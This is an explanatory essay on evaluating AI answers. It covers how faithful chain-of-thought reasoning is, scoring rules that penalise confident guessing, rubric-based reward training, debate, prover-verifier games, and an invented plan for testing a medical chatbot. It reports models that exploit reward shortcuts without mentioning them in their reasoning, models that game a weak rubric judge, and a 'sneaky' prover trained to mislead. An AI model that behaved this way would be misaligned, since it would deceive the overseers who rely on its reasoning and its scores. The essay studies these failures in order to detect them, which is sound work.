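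In another experiment, the researchers trained models in settings with a shortcut to a high reward. The models learned to take the shortcut on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. Reading the reasoning in those five settings would therefore rarely reveal the behaviour.

Both studies used hints that a model could follow without working anything out. In August 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tried more complicated hints, which models could use only by reasoning through them. The stated reasoning then almost always showed the models using the hints, because they couldn't do the necessary calculations without writing them down. So the reasoning may be a good guide to influences that take effort to follow and a poor one to simple nudges, such as a user's opinion.

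In *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), Guan and colleagues at OpenAI studied how well an observer can predict a model's behaviour by reading its reasoning. They found that most frontier models were fairly but not perfectly predictable, and that longer reasoning generally helped the observer. This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' findings, because reasoning can omit a hint and still reveal a lot about what the model is doing.

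An evaluator needs the full reasoning for any of these tests. OpenAI's October release contains accounts of the model's reasoning for only ten groups of results, and those are abridged. Leech and colleagues object to calling them "reasoning traces". If a summary doesn't mention a hint, the evaluator can't tell whether the model's full reasoning mentioned it. Even with the full text, these tests cover only the influences the evaluator thought to plant. A model that reports every hint about option C might still leave out what it has inferred about the user's politics.

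### When unfaithful reasons are good enough

Unfaithful reasons can still support a conclusion, as a valid proof does however the model found it. In most hint tests, the hint points to a wrong answer, so no explanation can prove that answer from true premises with valid steps. A careful checker will find a false claim or a step that doesn't follow, even without knowing about the hint.

The reply is weaker when the reasons are inconclusive, as they are for most practical decisions. Suppose a council asks a model whether to repair or replace a bridge, and mentions that the mayor wants a new one. The model recommends replacement and gives five reasons. All five are true, supported by the sources, and count in favour of a new bridge. But there may be five equally good reasons for repair, and the mayor's preference may have determined which five the model gave.

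Faithfulness matters to a doctor adapting advice for the next patient or a regulator looking for discrimination, and here it matters even to someone who cares only about this one decision. The council can delete the sentence about the mayor and ask again several times. If the model now usually recommends repair, the mayor's wishes were influencing the advice. It would then help to ask the model for the best case for repair, a simple form of debate, and to have someone check the sources for that case too.

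## Scoring answers so that unsupported confidence costs something

After checking an answer's claims, sources and steps, an evaluator has to turn the findings into a score. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or no answer, so a model loses nothing by guessing.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Suppose a model has a one-in-twenty chance of guessing the year a bridge opened. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess scores 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares this to an exam in which students bluff because blank answers earn nothing. Of the ten influential benchmarks the paper examines, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give that response less credit than an answer with factual errors.

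Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in the question and to score answers as follows:

- a correct answer earns 1
- "I don't know" earns 0
- a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t)

If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 paper says 2, but its formula gives 3.) If a model is 60% sure of 1931, its expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should decline. At 80%, the expected score is 0.2, so it should answer.

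The penalty can reverse a ranking. *Nature* published a later version of the paper in 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, which reports how two OpenAI models did on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last two columns below apply penalties to those results:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score if errors cost 0 | Score if errors cost 1 | Score if errors cost 3 |
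| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 0.16 | −0.05 | −0.46 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 0.21 | −0.56 | −2.10 |

The table shows higher accuracy for o4-mini, but also almost four wrong answers for every right one. When the researchers told both models always to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the table therefore came from declining to answer, not from being less able to answer correctly.

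The models in the table had no instructions about penalties, which is why Kalai and colleagues want the threshold in the question. They tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, along with a simple precaution in which the model answers twice and declines if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the precaution lowered all four scores, Gemini's from 0.71 to 0.61. When the question included the scoring rule and one point was deducted for each error, the precaution raised all four scores, GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30, which would give a developer who wanted a good score a reason to adopt it.

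However, stating the penalty wasn't enough to make the models cautious. Without the precaution, all four scored below zero when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. Users also rarely say how sure they want a model to be, as the paper acknowledges. Someone has to choose t for them, and it should be higher for the council's bronze plaque than for an argument in a pub.

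### Scoring the stated confidence

A threshold treats a model that is 76% sure the same as one that is 99% sure. An evaluator can instead ask for a probability and use a proper scoring rule, under which a model gets its best expected score by reporting its real chance of being right. The Brier score is

(q − a)²,

where q is the stated confidence and a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right about the bridge:

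| Stated confidence | Score if right | Score if wrong | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

Claiming 90% adds 0.09 to the expected score, which is the square of the exaggeration.

Used alone, the Brier score gives a perfect 0 to a model that always answers with a wrong year and reports no confidence in it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prevent this by giving one point for a correct answer and then subtracting the Brier score. A model that honestly reports its chance p of being correct then has an expected score of p − p(1 − p), or p², so it does best by giving the answer it considers most likely to be correct.

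With other proper scoring rules, an answer certain to be wrong can score better than a plausible one with accurately stated confidence. The logarithmic penalty is −ln of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, right or wrong. If Damani and colleagues had subtracted that instead, a model with a 30% chance of being right that stated 30% confidence would score 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31 on average. It could score 0 by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence.

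They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. Training for correctness alone produced 63.0% accuracy and an expected calibration error of 0.37. This error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by confidence. With the Brier term, accuracy was 62.1% and the error was 0.03. On six other sets of questions, the Brier term reduced the error from 0.46 to 0.21. An error of 0.21 is still large, so a developer shouldn't assume that calibration learned on one kind of question will carry over to another.

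Neither scoring method accounts for the reasons behind an answer. A system that cites council minutes and one that cites invented books get the same scores if both answer correctly for 90% of the bridges and attach 90% confidence to every answer.

### Marks for facts, evidence and steps

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for what a good answer should contain or avoid. A judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each question and used the scores to train a model. Their weights were 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall, 0.7 for important criteria and 0.3 for optional ones.

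Here is a carelessly written rubric for the bridge that uses three of those weights:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives 1931 | 1.0 | met | not met |
| Cites a record of the opening | 1.0 | met | not met |
| Explains why the town needed a bridge | 0.7 | not met | met |
| Says how the council paid | 0.7 | not met | met |
| Says when the piers went up | 0.7 | not met | met |
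| Says who opened it | 0.3 | not met | met |

A scores 2.0/4.4, or 0.45, and C scores 2.4/4.4, or 0.55. C scores higher even though its history is invented, because four of the criteria depend only on whether something is present. B would tie with A unless the judge looked up the book.

Early results with rubrics were good. Gunjal and colleagues tested models on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Models trained on a judge's overall mark out of ten scored 23.9%. Those trained on model-written rubrics scored 32.0%, or 35.9% if the rubric-writing model had a reference answer, and those trained on human-written rubrics scored 34.8%. A reference answer seems to matter more than who writes the rubric, although *ConRub-Med* (2026) cites a benchmark that found a persistent gap between rubrics written by experts and those written by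 models.

But GPT-4o-mini did the grading in both training and evaluation, so some of the gain could come from learning what that judge wrongly accepts. Several of the same researchers later found this happening in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), where they trained models against GPT-4o-mini and had three stronger models regrade the answers. In medicine, among the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly begun to mark as met, the share that all three stronger judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. The weak judge would accept one item when a criterion asked for two, or credit a claim that the answer only implied. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a similar failure, "vacuous credit", in which the judge gives marks for information that isn't in the answer at all.

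A stronger training judge kept that share between 15% and 21% in medicine, but it couldn't repair the rubric. When the three reference models compared answers using the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the *untrained* model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness and lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, and less than 9% for avoiding errors or unwanted material. It is much easier to list what an answer should mention than all the ways it could go wrong. (The reference judges were models too, so they may share some blind spots.)

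*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that rubric training raised a small model's score on HealthBench's ordinary criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on physicians' criteria kept out of training, which ask whether the answer makes the right decision for this user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The paper blames adding up marks across criteria, which lets a model miss the decision that matters and earn the marks back with advice nobody asked for. Told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was not to bury the referral in text.

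To fix this, the paper groups related criteria, gives credit only if the whole group is met, and voids the group if the answer does something such as delaying urgent care. This raised the two scores to 35.0 and 36.8. The second is much better than 26.0 but still far below the untrained model's 54.1. A language model did the grading, so clinicians might have scored the answers differently. Still, grouping seems a sensible precaution. In the bridge rubric, C would score 0 under a rule that gave no credit without the date and a real record.

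Rubric training doesn't always make answers longer. In *Autorubric* (2026), a model's score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 after training on expert-checked criteria for following instructions, while its answers became a third shorter. The test used only 81 prompts, which were also used to choose the best version of the model, so the gain is probably slightly overstated. The criteria concerned instructions rather than medical facts, and padding may help less when a prompt states its requirements exactly.

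### Giving the other side a turn

A rubric works only if somebody knows beforehand what a good answer contains. Debate is meant for cases where the judge knows less than the model. Two models argue for different answers, each can attack the other's case, and the judge picks an answer. The hope is that a false answer is harder to defend against an informed opponent.

Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) on reading questions with two possible answers. The debaters could read and quote the passage. The judge saw only the debate, with a mark on each quotation that came from the passage. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they saw neither the passage nor a debate. Weaker language models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%.

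Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate, the opposite of what Wen and colleagues found. One of many differences between the experiments is that Wen's readers saw only one argument, and nobody had a reason to point out its invented quotation.

Other tests of debate were less encouraging. Parrish and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, gave people arguments for both answers and a round of counterarguments, but people did about as well without them. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used language models as judges on a wider range of tasks. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser assigned to argue for a right or a wrong answer. They also did better with debate than alone when the debaters had a passage the judge couldn't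 see, but the results were mixed when both had the same information. So debate may help mainly by giving judges evidence they lack.

Whether true claims are more persuasive than false ones depends on what the listener already believes. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that language models persuaded people of false claims as easily as true ones when those people weren't already confident. False claims did worse only with people who were already confident of the truth. Each person talked with one model, so true claims might regain their advantage if an opponent argued the other side. But the results suggest that a judge who knows little about bridges can't rely on a false case sounding weaker, and that the debaters must give evidence the judge can verify.

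Debate also depends on one of the sides being right. If two models argue for 1928 and 1934 and both are wrong, even a careful judge will pick a wrong year unless "neither" is an option.

### Training for solutions that people can check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained models to write solutions that are easier to check. They used school mathematics problems, whose answers are known, and repeated three steps:

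1. Train a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. Train a "helpful" prover to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. Train a "sneaky" prover to write wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.

The sneaky solutions expose the verifier's weaknesses, so it becomes harder to fool in the next round. The verifier is deliberately small because a solution that a weak verifier can check may also be easy for a person in a hurry to check.

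This carried over to people with limited time, who judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately as training went on. They judged the sneaky prover's solutions less accurately, so the method also produces a model that is good at misleading people, which developers must be careful not to release.

The method needs problems with known answers, because the verifier learns from solutions labelled right or wrong. School mathematics has many such problems, but a medical question may have several defensible answers and no agreed label. A prover might also learn to write solutions that the verifier scores highly but that don't help a doctor, so researchers have to repeat the test with people in each new field.

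### A worked plan for medical answers

Suppose a developer saved eight copies of a medical chatbot while training it and wants to release the best one if it improves on the version in use.

Each copy of the chatbot is scored on 300 questions that patients have asked. For each question, a language model drafts a rubric from the relevant clinical guideline, and a doctor corrects it. One group of criteria covers whether the advice is right for this patient, and the other covers whether the cited passages support it. An answer passes only if it meets every criterion in both groups. The chatbot is told to answer only if it is more than 90% sure. An automated judge with access to the guideline gives 1 for a pass, 0 for declining and −9 for anything else, and the copy with the highest average is selected. Declining could harm a patient with chest pain, so on urgent questions an answer that fails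 to send the patient to hospital counts as wrong, even if the chatbot says it doesn't know.

The independent check uses 200 questions that nobody has used for training or for choosing a copy. Doctors wrote the answer keys. Doctors grade the answers from the selected copy and the version in use without knowing which is which. They open the cited sources and record separately whether the advice is right and whether the sources support it. A second doctor regrades a quarter of the answers.

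The doctors also read 40 answers chosen because they look suspicious. The developer can find these with a method from *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which grades each answer with the training judge and again with a stronger judge from another model family. Answers that only the training judge passes are good candidates. The evaluator should report results for these 40 separately, since they are a poor guide to how common errors are.

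In this invented result, the judge passed every answer that the doctors accepted, along with some that they rejected:

| Result on 200 questions | Version in use | Selected copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right and supported | 150 | 160 |
| Declined | 36 | 8 |
| Wrong or unsupported | 14 | 32 |
| Wrong or unsupported, but passed by the judge | 5 | 24 |
| Average score from the judge | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Average score from the doctors | 0.12 | −0.64 |

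The selected copy gives more good answers, and the judge's score rises. But it has almost stopped declining to answer, and by the doctors' grades it would score higher if it declined every question. If both versions got the same 8 questions wrong, the selected copy fixed 6 errors and introduced 24. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about once in 700 tries.

The evaluator should write down before grading what would count against the score. Three results would be enough here:

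- The judge's average rises and the doctors' average doesn't.
- The judge passes a larger share of the answers that the doctors reject (here 75% instead of 36%).
- The gap between the training judge and the stronger judge grows from one saved copy to the next.

The third doesn't require doctors, so the developer can track it throughout training. It can indicate a problem but not prove one, because the stronger judge can be wrong too.

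The cost depends on how long each task takes. These times are assumptions, and a trial with a few doctors should replace them:

| Task | Amount | Minutes each | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct the draft rubrics | 300 | 5 | 25 |
| Write the held-back answer keys | 200 | 15 | 50 |
| Grade both versions' answers | 400 | 12 | 80 |
| Regrade a quarter of them | 100 | 12 | 20 |
| Read the suspicious answers | 40 | 12 | 8 |
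| Settle disagreements | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Total | | | 188 |

That is nearly five weeks of one doctor's time, and the test is still fairly insensitive. If both versions fail on the same 4% of questions, a 200-question test would miss a rise in wrong answers from 7% to 12% about four times in ten. Using 340 questions would reduce that to about two in ten but add roughly 90 hours for the extra keys and first grading. A developer without the resources for this should test fewer copies or releases before reducing the doctors' time per answer, because hurried doctors would reintroduce the errors the check is meant to find.

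If the selected copy fails, the developer can add the errors the doctors found to the rubric as pitfalls and train again. The 200 questions have then influenced the training, so the next release needs new ones, and their keys take another 50 hours. For legal answers, statutes and cases replace guidelines, and each key has to state the jurisdiction and date, because an answer can be right in one country or year and wrong in another.
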